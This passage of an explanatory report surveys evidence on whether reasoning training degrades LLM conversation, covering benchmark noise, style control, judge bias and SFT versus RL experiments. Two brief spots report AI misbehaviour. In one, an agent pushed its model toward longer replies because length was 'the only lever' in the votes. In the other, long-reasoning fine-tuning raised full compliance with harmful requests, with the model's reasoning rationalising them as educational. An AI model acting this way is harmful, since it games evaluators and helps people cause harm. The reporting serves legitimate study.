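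Some of these changes are luck. A model may guess correctly the first time and incorrectly the second, without having known the answer either time. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random from the *k* options. With four options, there should be one lucky guess for every three unlucky ones, so the share of lucky answers is the share of wrong answers divided by three. In general:

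chance forgetting = (1 − accuracy before) ÷ (*k* − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

They subtract this from the measured forgetting and treat any negative result as zero. The correction for backward transfer has the same value.

Harmon and colleagues give the example of a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on four-option questions. They put its raw forgetting at 10% and its forgetting after correcting for chance at "only about 6%". But their formula gives chance forgetting of 0.2 ÷ 3 × 0.3 = 0.02, or 2 points, which leaves 8 points. The 6% figure also appears in the version they published at ICLR in 2026.

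The raw figure of 10% is also only a minimum. Accuracy falls by 10 points if 10% of the answers change from right to wrong and none change from wrong to right, but also if 15% change from right to wrong and 5% change from wrong to right. In the second case, forgetting after the correction is 13%. The two accuracy scores can't distinguish these cases, so the results for individual questions are needed.

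The correction is probably too small, even on its own assumptions. It treats a lucky answer as no more likely than any other to be wrong the second time, which in this example means a 30% chance. But a model guessing among four options will be wrong 75% of the time. Suppose a model scores 80%, answers 73.3% of the questions correctly without guessing, and guesses on the other 26.7%. If it takes the test twice without changing, 26.7% × ¼ × ¾ = 5% of its answers should go from right to wrong by luck alone. The formula removes only 1.3 points, so the result would still show 3.7% forgetting when there was none.

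In practice the error should be smaller, because models tend to repeat their wrong answers instead of guessing afresh. INTELLECT-2, one of the models that Harmon and colleagues tested, gives a rough estimate of the noise. They suspect that its training barely changed it, and they measured 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer after the correction. However, INTELLECT-2 knew most of the answers and so had little need to guess. For a model that knows only half of them, like Qwen2.5-Coder on logic, pure guessing could leave almost 5 points of apparent forgetting after the correction. As much as half of Qwen2.5-Coder's 9.5% forgetting might therefore be due to chance.

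A simple control would be to run the unchanged checkpoint twice and count how many answers flip. In the 2026 version of their paper, Harmon and colleagues also recommend calculating forgetting over several runs.

Even a perfect count of forgotten answers would show little about how a model behaves in conversation, because its behaviour could change while it kept every fact it knew. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) built CapTrack, a set of tests that covers default behaviour and robustness as well as knowledge. They found marked changes in all three after post-training, with the largest relative changes after instruction fine-tuning.

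### Differences between runs

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same model can get different scores on the same test. The random choices depend on a number called a seed. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models with 20 seeds each. On AIME 2024, scores varied by up to 15 points across seeds. The test has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

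For one of these models, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, Hochlehnert and colleagues report an average score of 28.7 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8. If a researcher ran this model once before and once after further training that had no effect, the difference between the two scores would have a standard deviation of about 6.8 points. The score would fall by 7 points or more about one time in seven. With ten runs before and ten after, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages would be about 2.1 points, and chance would be very unlikely to produce a 7-point fall. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

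Test settings can matter as much as luck. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computers moved them by up to 8 points. One model scored 22.2 on AIME 2024 with one evaluation program and 17.7 with another. Scores also fell without the chat template, the formatting that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Comparing an old score from one laboratory with a new score from another may therefore show a decline that neither would find by itself.

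Noise can also make reasoning training look more effective than it is. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested small models that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning. Most of those that started from models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers showed no significant gain over their starting point. A study that combines an inflated gain in mathematics with a chance drop in conversation scores will report a trade-off that does not exist.

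Scores on larger tests vary less when the test is repeated. In *LongR* (2026), a study of reasoning over long documents, one checkpoint scored 35.79, 36.23 and 37.77 on the LongBench v2 benchmark with three seeds. Most chat benchmarks also have hundreds of prompts. But repeated testing can't show whether a second training run with the same recipe would produce the same decline. Most studies train each model only once because training is expensive. Each agent in *RSI Arena*, for example, had a single attempt.

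### Length and formatting

Conversation rarely has one correct answer, so tests of it depend on someone's preference, and people tend to prefer long answers. In the first round of votes that Huang and colleagues collected, the longer answer won 72% of the time when voters picked a winner, including 57% when it was only slightly longer and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. If reasoning training shortens a model's replies, its rating can therefore fall even though each reply is as useful as before. The rating can also hide a decline if training makes the replies longer.

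Arena, the best-known public ranking of chatbots by human votes, deals with this through "style control", which has been its default since May 2025. The ranking starts from a standard statistical model in which the chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their ratings. Style control adds terms for the differences in length, headers, bold text and lists:

log-odds of a vote for A = ln 10 × (rating of A − rating of B) ÷ 400 + the sum of (weight × difference) for each style feature

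The difference in length is (A's length − B's length) ÷ (A's length + B's length), so an answer of 600 tokens against one of 200 gives 0.5. The calculation rescales these differences to make the weights comparable, and estimates the weights from the votes along with the ratings. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the aim as finding out what people would prefer if every model had the same style, and reports that length had the strongest effect. In the second round of *RSI Arena*, the weight for length was 0.394, which means that if two models had equal ratings, an answer longer by one standard deviation would get about 60% of the votes.

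Correcting for style can change a ranking. In the first round, Nvidia's assistant led the best agent-trained model by 1,182 to 1,161 without style control. With style control, the two were level, at 1,094 and 1,095.

However, style control can't cleanly separate style from substance. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came last in the first round, when its median answer was 61 tokens. After more training, the median was 508 tokens, and the model's style-controlled rating rose from 207 points below Nvidia's assistant to 35 below. Some of that gain was probably real, because very short answers often leave out something the user needs. But another agent concluded from the votes that length was "the only lever" and pushed its model towards longer replies.

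The style features also overlap, so the weight of each depends on what else the analysis includes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French chatbot arena, found that bold text raised the odds of winning by 20.4% when the analysis included only formatting, but by 11.0% when it also included length and language.

Complaints about conversation raise a further difficulty because they are often partly about formatting. If a user describes a bereavement and gets a bulleted list in reply, the format is a good reason to vote against it. Style control would remove some of that vote's effect from the rating because it adjusts for presentation. Ratings with and without style control measure different things, so any report of a decline should include both.

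### Judges that reward fluent prose

LLM judges are cheaper than human voters but can favour the kind of writing that models produce. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section from published scientific papers and had two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, write replacements. The same models then compared each replacement with the original, in both orders, and chose the replacement between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time. When they used a scoring guide that GPT-5.6 had helped to create, they chose the replacement every time.

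The scoring guides listed claims, methods and results that the section should mention. A section that summarised the whole paper therefore scored well, and the human author lost points for leaving out material that belonged elsewhere. Li and colleagues then had a model repeatedly rewrite the instructions for producing these guides to favour the human versions. In one trial, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for the human sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for the model's.

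This reversal does not prove that the first judges were wrong, because Li and colleagues assumed that the human sections were better and adjusted the scoring until it agreed. But the new guides also favoured human writing in papers that Li and colleagues had not used to adjust the scoring. When they trained a model with such guides, they preferred its paper sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2 in a blind comparison, and its stories by 19 to 1. Both tests were small, the researchers themselves were the readers, and neither test compared a model's writing with a person's.

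In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and an LLM rated the same stories without being told who had written them. The LLM favoured AI-written stories, and its ratings differed from the human ones on all 11 aspects of creativity. It also gave every AI-written story a perfect score for originality and some other aspects, even though the stories came from different models. A judge that gives two models full marks can't detect a decline from one to the next.

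*CLIN* (2026) found a similar weakness in seven LLM judges of short Persian literary texts. None agreed well with human readers about emotion or attractiveness. On texts written by models, the judges agreed even less with human readers about emotion and overall creativity.

LLM judges do better on general helpfulness. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, the ranking from WildBench, which uses an LLM judge, correlated at 0.95 with the human ranking of the ten models, though part of that agreement may arise because both humans and the LLM judge rate long answers higher. In the second round, the correlation was 0.79. LLM judges are therefore most useful for comparing assistants that differ a lot in general quality, and least reliable on emotion and prose, where the damage and neglect views differ.

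A judge can also have a strong bias even if it agrees with people overall. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested LLMs as reviewers of scientific papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with human reviewers slightly more than they agreed with each other, but it favoured text that sounded like a native speaker's by 4.3 to 1. The ratio was 6.8 to 1 for GPT-5.5 and 2.2 to 1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.5 also gave higher scores to papers rewritten to sound more confident. If reasoning training discourages a model from admitting uncertainty, as the earlier-checkpoint essay suggests, such a judge might score the change as an improvement.

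Human raters have biases too. In *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025), 556 people and 13 AI models judged passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau alongside versions by GPT-4, sometimes with false labels. Both groups rated a passage lower when it was labeled as AI-written, and the effect was larger among the AI judges. People who know that a reply comes from a model with a reputation for bad prose may also mark it down. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) adds that human ratings depend on who the readers are and how researchers question them. Professional editors and people looking for comfort could reasonably disagree about the same reply.

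### Checking a claimed decline

Five questions help in judging any report that reasoning training has made a model worse at conversation:

- Did the researchers compare the model with the checkpoint that the training started from, rather than with another product?
- Did both models get the same prompt, with enough room to finish and the right chat template for each? Someone should also read a sample of the failed replies to see whether the answers were wrong or just in an unexpected form.
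- Are there results for individual questions, from several runs? The number of answers that changed should be well above the number that change when the original model takes the test twice.
- Do several LLM judges from different developers agree, with the answers shown in both orders, and does the decline appear both with and without style control?
- Did people who resemble the model's actual users also rate the replies, without knowing which model wrote them?

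## Does training on mathematics lower other scores?

Researchers can test the effects of reasoning training by training copies of one model in different ways and running the same tests on each. In most such experiments, reinforcement learning on mathematics leaves other scores about the same or raises them. Supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions often lowers them, at least early in training, although part of the reported drop comes from how the tests are scored. Many of these experiments start from base models, so they show more about gains the models missed than about abilities they lost.

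### An audit of reasoning models

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available models on three groups of four benchmarks. The first group covered mathematics, and the second covered other reasoning, such as programming, science and planning. The third group needed little reasoning and is the closest the study comes to testing conversation. It included IFEval; CoQA, which asks linked questions about a passage; HaluEval, which asks whether a text contains made-up information; and MC-TACO, which tests common sense about time.

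To compare models that had improved at mathematics by different amounts, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. For each benchmark, they divided the change in a model's score by its score before training. They then averaged these relative gains within each group:

Transferability Index = (average relative gain on the non-reasoning tests ÷ average relative gain on mathematics) × 100

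If a model's mathematics score rose, a positive index means its other scores also rose on average, and a negative index means they fell. All nine SFT models in the main comparison had a negative index, from −3.1 to −166.3. Five of the six models trained with reinforcement learning had a positive index, from 11.4 to 104.5.

However, all six reinforcement learning models started from base models, while seven of the nine SFT models started from finished assistants. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting point for three of those seven, scored 80.0 on IFEval, compared with 47.4 for the matching base model. A finished assistant's score can fall much further, so the audit alone can't show that SFT was the cause.

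One reinforcement learning model, DAPO-Qwen-32B, also did badly. Its IFEval score fell from 83.8 to 59.8 and its HaluEval score from 52.1 to 25.5. Its index was only −6.8 because the index divides by the gain in mathematics scores, which was large. The starting IFEval score is oddly high, since the finished assistant built on the same base scored only 79.1, so the true fall may be smaller. Even so, this is the clearest sign in the audit that rewarding correct answers can harm instruction following.

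### The same problems with different training

To remove the difference in starting points, Huan and colleagues trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. Two copies went through SFT on solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, after the researchers discarded solutions with wrong answers. One copy trained on solutions with long reasoning, and the other on direct solutions. Another copy went through reinforcement learning with GRPO, with a reward only for a correct final answer.

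| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | IFEval | CoQA | HaluEval | MC-TACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.0 | 60.4 | 69.2 | 10.0 | 35.7 | 67.7 |
| SFT, long reasoning | 52.0 | 85.0 | 42.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 38.2 |
| SFT, direct solutions | 16.0 | 77.2 | 41.4 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 66.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.7 | 87.8 | 70.0 | 28.2 | 40.7 | 74.0 |

The reinforcement learning copy improved most at mathematics and lost nothing on the other tests. Both SFT copies lost about 27 points on IFEval. If answer-only rewards were the main cause of damage, the reinforcement learning copy should have lost more than the SFT copies, because it received only a mark for each answer while they imitated complete written solutions.

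The index is less informative here than the scores themselves. The reinforcement learning copy has an index of 29.3, but nearly nine-tenths of its average gain on the non-reasoning tests comes from CoQA, where a rise from 10.0 to 28.2 counts as a gain of 182%. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5. The copy trained on direct solutions had smaller drops in its non-reasoning scores than the copy trained on long reasoning, but its index is much lower (−250.2 against −41.2) because it learned less mathematics.

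### How much of the fall is real

Some scores in the table are too low to be credible measures of ability. Guessing on HaluEval's yes-or-no questions would score about 50, so a score of 2.3 must mean the scoring program missed most of the answers. The base model and the reinforcement learning copy also scored below 50, so part of the difference between them may come from how often each gave a usable answer. CoQA has a similar problem, since Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a capable assistant, scored only 9.4 on it.

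Huan and colleagues also tested the finished Qwen3-14B assistant with its thinking mode on and off. The same weights scored 2.6 on CoQA, 5.5 on HaluEval and 42.9 on IFEval with thinking on, and 44.1, 70.7 and 90.5 with it off. The scores with thinking on closely match those of the SFT copy that learned long reasoning. If the program checked the reasoning as well as the reply, a model told to avoid commas would fail as soon as its reasoning contained one.

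However, the copy trained on direct solutions scored just as badly on IFEval, at 41.4, although it had no long reasoning to interfere with the program's checks. One of the printed replies also shows a failure that any user would notice. The prompt asked for a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets, and told the model to repeat the request before answering. The SFT copy went over the instructions repeatedly for thousands of tokens and never wrote the email. The reinforcement learning copy wrote a usable email, although it repeated a sentence it should have left out and used a plain subject line instead of a title in brackets.

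A later experiment suggests that the real loss was smaller than 27 points. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions also written by Qwen3-32B. They removed the reasoning before scoring IFEval. After one pass through the data, the IFEval score fell from 64.2 to 54.3, while the HaluEval score rose from 54.7 to 76.0. The 10-point drop in instruction following is still substantial, but the earlier collapse on HaluEval did not recur.

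### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

SFT may train a model on examples that differ greatly from anything it would write itself. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, so the model tends to stay closer to its earlier behaviour.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give a mathematical version of this argument. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly with a full explanation 30% of the time, correctly but tersely 10% of the time, and wrongly 60% of the time. Discarding the wrong answers leaves full explanations in 75% of cases and terse ones in 25%, the same ratio of three to one as before. Of all the ways to answer correctly every time, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original model:

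KL divergence = ln(1 ÷ original probability of a correct answer) = ln(1 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.92

If SFT instead trained the model to give only the terse answer, the divergence would be ln(1 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 2.30. If it trained the model to give only an answer that the original model would write once in a thousand attempts, the divergence would be about 6.9. All three trained models would get full marks, even though their divergences from the original model would be very different.

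Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the closest of these solutions. The proof does not cover a real neural network trained for a limited time, but it shows why a model's manner need not change when the reward ignores it. In the example, the model keeps its mix of full and terse answers because both are equally correct. If terse answers were right more often, the mix would shift, as with the curt answers discussed earlier.

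They tested the idea on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small model already trained as an assistant, which they trained separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For each task they trained dozens of copies with different settings, to compare SFT and reinforcement learning at the same level of success on the new task. They then averaged each copy's performance on six older skills, including instruction following, general knowledge and programming. This average hardly changed as the new skill improved with reinforcement learning, but it fell with SFT, most sharply for mathematics, where even small gains came with a large loss.

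Across these models, KL divergence on the new task explained about 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a much smaller image-recognition experiment, where the researchers could train many models to completion, it explained 96%. The size of the change in a model's weights predicted forgetting much less accurately.

In the image experiment, the researchers also calculated which training labels would give perfect accuracy with the least divergence. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as reinforcement learning itself. So SFT does not have to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning if the examples are close to what the model would already produce.

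Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT because it trains the model away from wrong answers as well as toward correct ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two differences separately on the chemistry task. A model trained only on its own correct answers forgot as little as one trained with GRPO, while a model whose training used wrong answers from another model forgot about as much as one trained with SFT. Forgetting therefore depended on whether the model learned from its own answers.

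Huan and colleagues found the same pattern in their larger models. On IFEval prompts, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.283 for the SFT copy trained on direct solutions and 0.019 for the reinforcement learning copy. They had switched off the KL penalty, as had Shenfeld and colleagues, so a model can stay close to its starting point without one. Their measurements of how training changed the models' internal activity fit the pattern less well. On the non-reasoning tests, the shift was almost the same for the long-reasoning SFT copy (38.2) as for the reinforcement learning copy (36.9), despite the large gap between the two copies' scores.

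Neither study settles what happens in a large commercial model. Shenfeld and colleagues say that the relation between KL divergence and forgetting is untested at that scale. A model's conversational manner can also change even when divergence on mathematics is small, because an average over many tokens can hide changes in a few habits that readers notice.

### Longer training and better examples

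Ren and colleagues question whether SFT itself causes the losses. They trained for eight passes through the data instead of one and tested the model during training. The table gives averages over three runs. The AlpacaEval column shows a reward model's average score for the replies, so it is not comparable with the win rates in other papers.

| Training updates | IFEval | AlpacaEval (reward score) | Average length of IFEval output, in tokens |
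|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 64.2 | 0.53 | 3,700 |
| 20 | 35.6 | −1.94 | 28,300 |
| 40 | 45.4 | −0.30 | 14,000 |
| 80 | 58.2 | 0.53 | 8,900 |
| 160 | 61.7 | 1.03 | 6,900 |
| 320 | 65.9 | 1.32 | 4,200 |
| 640 | 68.4 | 1.49 | 3,800 |

Both scores fell steeply at first, then recovered and passed the base model's. The early drop probably happened because the model had learned to start reasoning but not yet to stop. After 20 updates, the average output on IFEval was close to the limit of 32,768 tokens, so many replies must have been cut off. A researcher who tested only this checkpoint would miss the recovery and conclude that training on mathematics had made the model much worse.

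Short training doesn't fully explain Huan and colleagues' result, though. Their SFT run lasted about 138 updates, with twice as many examples in each. After a similar number of updates or examples, the model in the table was within about 6 points of its starting score on IFEval. The other 20 points or so probably come from differences in scoring, training examples, or both.

The choice of examples made a large difference. Ren and colleagues trained the same base model on four sets of about 20,000 examples, with eight passes through each:

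| Training examples | MATH500 | IFEval | AlpacaEval (reward score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8 | 64.2 | 0.53 |
| Solutions with long reasoning | 95.1 | 68.9 | 1.42 |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 82.4 | 71.7 | 2.11 |
| Short human-written solutions of mixed quality | 74.8 | 52.8 | −0.45 |
| Long reasoning about a simple number game | 91.5 | 61.3 | 1.36 |

Training on the human-written solutions, which often skipped steps, did the most harm and didn't improve mathematics. Training on long reasoning caused no loss by the end, but the model trained on the same solutions without the reasoning followed instructions slightly better and wrote replies that the reward model scored clearly higher. That model was far worse at mathematics, so on these tests there was a trade-off between mathematics and the other skills.

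Not every model recovered. After the same training, IFEval fell from 51.1 to 46.9 for InternLM2.5-20B and from 55.2 to 42.3 for Granite-4.1-8B, although the reward score rose for both. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, hardly improved at anything and kept writing very long replies. Ren and colleagues conclude that a model without enough existing ability copies the length of the reasoning without learning how to reason. But training Qwen3-14B-Base on long reasoning about code instead of mathematics raised IFEval to 73.7.

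They also ran GRPO on the same mathematics problems, in two versions with different formatting rewards. The two versions scored 65.9 and 69.7 on IFEval, and their AlpacaEval reward scores were 0.68 and 0.58. These scores are slightly above the base model's, so rewarding answers did no visible harm. But SFT on clean, well-written solutions to the same problems raised the AlpacaEval score much more, to 2.11. Answer-only rewards were therefore worse for conversation than well-written solutions, as the damage view predicts, but only because they improved it less.

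The GRPO run may have been weak. It reached at most 19.7 on AIME 2024, while Huan and colleagues reached 55.7 with GRPO on the same base model. Ren and colleagues matched the two methods on the number of updates rather than the amount of computation, and they caution against treating their result as a general ranking of the methods.

One loss did not recover with longer training. The researchers gave the models 300 harmful requests and counted how often the models complied fully. The rate rose from 20.0% for the base model to 53.7% after SFT on long reasoning, but only to 23.3% after SFT on the same solutions without the reasoning. After long-reasoning training, the model's reasoning often justified complying, for instance by concluding that the request was for educational purposes. The result shows that mathematics training can weaken a behaviour unrelated to mathematics, although refusing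 harmful requests is not one of the five parts of conversation discussed here.

### What mathematics training leaves out

The experiments described so far compare ways of training on mathematics, but a developer also has to decide how much to train on it. Yin and colleagues compared reinforcement learning on mathematics with reinforcement learning on chat. As described earlier, training on mathematics with an answer checker raised their base model's AlpacaEval score, but left it 31 points below the score of a copy trained on chat with a reward model. The two copies were almost equal on MATH500, where the mathematics-trained one scored 79.8 and the chat-trained one 79.2. The gap was larger on the harder AIME competitions, at 14.3 against 11.7.

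The model scored 34.8 on AlpacaEval after training on about 1,000 chat prompts, compared with 29.9 after training on 5,000 mathematics prompts with four times as many updates. A model twice the size also scored higher after chat training (63.6) than after mathematics training (35.6).

Yin and colleagues also checked whether the gain in mathematics came from better formatting. They sorted the base model's errors on MATH500 and found that only 1.8% of its answers had correct reasoning in the wrong format. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20% after either kind of training. The improvement from the chat prompts is surprisingly large, since they contained little mathematics. One possible reason is that the reward model had learned to give higher scores to sound reasoning.

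After SFT on 5,000 worked mathematics solutions, the model scored 5.2 on AlpacaEval, and its MATH500 score fell from 71.6 to 65.8. SFT on 5,000 chat conversations instead lowered its AlpacaEval score to 2.6 and its MATH500 score to 46.2. SFT therefore did poorly with both kinds of data. Given the recovery that Ren and colleagues found, three passes through 5,000 examples may have been too few.

These models answered without a thinking mode and could use at most 3,072 tokens per answer during training. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of rewarding correct answers, but it can't show what happens when a model also learns to reason at great length.

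### Training that starts from a finished assistant

Yin and colleagues also repeated part of their experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small finished assistant, which gives a more direct test of loss:

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 20.8 | 26.0 |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 46.8 | 23.3 | 27.2 |
| Questions from many fields, answer checker | 42.6 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
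| Mathematics, reward model | 47.8 | 29.9 | 31.4 |
| Chat, reward model | 47.2 | 35.1 | 45.9 |

Mathematics training with an answer checker did not lower either chat score. This is direct evidence against the view that reasoning training makes models worse at conversation. However, the training also did little to improve mathematics, and training with weak benefits may have weak side effects too. The gap between mathematics and chat training remained large.

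Their experiments on training order give a less clear answer. The chat-trained Qwen model's AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2 after further training on mathematics. This 9-point fall is much larger than the 1.5-point difference between two runs of another of their recipes. But the starting score may have been unusually high. The same model had scored 45.1 two-thirds of the way through its chat training, and copies trained with two other reward models finished at about 54.

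Reversing the order, with mathematics first and chat last, didn't help on AlpacaEval, where the model scored 48.8, although it scored 80.3 on Arena-Hard. If the only problem were that later mathematics training erased what the model learned from chat, finishing with chat should have avoided it. Training with an answer checker didn't always lower the AlpacaEval score, which was almost unchanged at 60.4 when questions from many fields followed chat training.

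Models already trained as assistants have done worse after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on long reasoning. *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compared several reasoning models with the assistants that other researchers had built them from. MT-Bench is a two-turn chat test that an LLM judge scores out of 10.

| Starting assistant | Reasoning model | IFEval, before → after | MT-Bench, before → after |
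|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | OpenThinker-7B | 67.8 → 34.2 | 7.94 → 7.33 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | OpenThinker-32B | 77.3 → 54.2 | 8.32 → 8.16 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1.1-32B | 77.3 → 37.3 | 8.32 → 7.98 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 89.8 → 76.9 | 8.11 → 8.03 |

The losses were much larger for following precise instructions than for general chat. On MT-Bench, the models tended to lose more in the second turn than in the first, which suggests some difficulty keeping track of a conversation. Not all the training examples were purely mathematical, so the comparison shows the effect of imitating long reasoning rather than of mathematics itself.

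The reasoning itself accounts for part of the loss. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise s1.1-32B's reasoning, put the summary in place of the original, and let the model write its answer from there. Its IFEval score rose from 37.3 to about 60, which recovers more than half of the loss without any change to the weights. GPT-4o may have helped by restating instructions that the model had overlooked. In one example from another model, the reasoning understood the request but the final sentence contained an extra "the", which broke a rule about how the reply should end. (The next section looks at such failures in detail.)

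Not all SFT on long reasoning does this much harm. Huan and colleagues tested two models that other groups had made from the same assistant, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Both had gained about 40 points on AIME 2024, with s1.1-32B reaching 59.0 and LIMO-32B reaching 56.7. On IFEval, however, s1.1-32B fell 26 points, from 79.1 to 52.8, while LIMO-32B fell only 3 points, to 75.9. The training examples and settings must matter a great deal, and learning to reason does not have to cause a large loss.

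Zhao and colleagues could not make the same comparison for models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning, because the developers had not released checkpoints from before that training. Much of the evidence that reasoning training harms finished assistants therefore comes from SFT, while the evidence that reinforcement learning is safe comes from fairly small models and short runs. Olmo 3's AlpacaEval score fell during its longer run, as described earlier, which suggests that duration may matter, although that training was not purely mathematical.

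### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would start with a large assistant that already converses well and train three copies of it on the same mathematics problems. One copy would be trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers, one would imitate long reasoning, and one would imitate clear solutions without the reasoning. A fourth copy would get the same amount of chat training instead, to measure how much its conversation could have improved. The reinforcement learning would have to allow answers of tens of thousands of tokens and continue until the gains in mathematics were similar to those of commercial reasoning models.

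The researchers would need to test every copy at many points during training, because a single early test could catch a temporary dip and a single late one could miss a slow decline. They should compare copies that have reached the same level in mathematics, as well as copies that have used the same computing time. They would also have to repeat each training run, since two runs of the same recipe can differ by a few points on AlpacaEval. They would need to score only the final reply, not the reasoning before it.

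The results depend on the choice of tests as much as on the training. IFEval, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench test how well models follow precise instructions and answer general requests in one or two turns. None of the experiments in this section measured emotional support, role-play, cultural sensitivity or variety in prose.

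## Do reasoning models follow instructions less well?

Open reasoning models from early 2025 usually followed precise instructions less well than the assistants their developers started from. Evidence from 2026 is more mixed. Reasoning before answering helps models follow some instructions but makes them worse at following others, and training directly on instructions improves compliance with little loss in mathematics performance.

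### Constraints that a program can check

Most tests use constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit, a required language, a bulleted format or an exact closing phrase. IFEval contains 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint. IFBench covers 58 types meant to be unfamiliar to models, according to *All evaluations*, a list of benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions that combine constraints, for example by making one depend on another, and uses an LLM judge where a program can't check them.

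*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) attached such constraints to math problems. A prompt in the style of its benchmark, MathIF, might read: "A cyclist rides 45 km in 3 hours. How far does she ride in 5 hours at the same speed? Do not use any commas. Finish with the exact phrase 'Any other questions?' and add nothing after it."

Suppose a model replies: "Her speed is 45 ÷ 3 = 15 km per hour, so in 5 hours she rides 75 km. Any other questions? I'm happy to help!" The answer is correct, but the comma after "hour" breaks one constraint and the offer of help breaks the other.

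MathIF has two scores for compliance. Hard accuracy counts a reply only if it meets every constraint, while soft accuracy is the share of constraints met. A reply that meets one of two constraints gets a soft accuracy of 0.5 but a hard accuracy of 0. Hard accuracy becomes stricter as constraints are added. A model that meets each constraint 70% of the time, independently of the others, will meet three out of three only 34% of the time.

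### What MathIF found

MathIF has 420 prompts, whose problems range from primary-school arithmetic to the AIME competition. Fu and colleagues wrote 15 constraints on length, wording, format, and how a reply begins or ends. A third of the prompts have one constraint, a third two, and a third three. Fu and colleagues tested 23 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows some of the results, including correctness with and without the constraints.

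| Model | All constraints met (%) | Correct, no constraints (%) | Correct, with constraints (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7 | 71.4 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8 | 72.6 | 70.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41.4 | 71.2 | 54.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 40.2 | 71.0 | 68.8 |
| s1-32B | 21.0 | 62.9 | 61.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.5 | 65.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 7.6 | 44.0 | 44.3 |

Qwen3-14B had the highest compliance of the 23 models, but it still broke at least one constraint in about half of its replies. The ranking includes no general-purpose assistants without reasoning training, so it can't show that reasoning models are worse than those assistants at following constraints.

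For that comparison, Fu and colleagues ran IFEval on three reasoning models and the assistants they were built from. Two of the pairs resemble those that Zhao and colleagues tested, and the losses were similar. In the third pair, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct scored 80.0, and OlympicCoder-32B, the reasoning model built from it, scored 57.1. All three reasoning models also scored 9 to 13 points lower than their assistants on FollowBench, another test of instruction following.

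Qwen3-14B failed more often on MathIF prompts with two constraints than on those with three. It met every constraint on 63.6% of prompts with one constraint, 40.7% of those with two, and 47.9% of those with three. The sets of three probably contained easier constraints, since the model met 60.7% of the individual constraints in pairs and 76.9% of those in sets of three.

### Longer reasoning and compliance

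Fu and colleagues sorted the replies of three models by the length of their reasoning and found that compliance fell as the reasoning got longer. But harder problems also need longer reasoning, and compliance was much lower on them. Qwen3-14B met all the constraints on 71.1% of primary-school problems but only 20.0% of AIME problems. Some of the AIME replies may also have reached the 16,384-token limit before giving an answer.

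To keep the difficulty constant, a further experiment used only the primary-school problems. Whenever a small model tried to stop reasoning, the researchers added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Soft accuracy declined steadily as the number of interruptions rose from two to eight. This is better evidence that longer reasoning itself makes models follow instructions less well, although a model forced to continue after it has finished may behave oddly for other reasons.

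They also trained the same small model further by reinforcement learning on mathematics, with different limits on the length of its answers. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, it met all the constraints on 19.1% of prompts and averaged 28.7 on mathematics tests. With a limit of about 8,000, the figures were 14.3% and 39.8. The difference in compliance is only 20 prompts out of 420, so it is modest evidence that a higher limit reduces compliance. Raising the limit from 4,000 to 8,000 lowered compliance without improving the mathematics score.

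### Training on 40,000 mathematics problems

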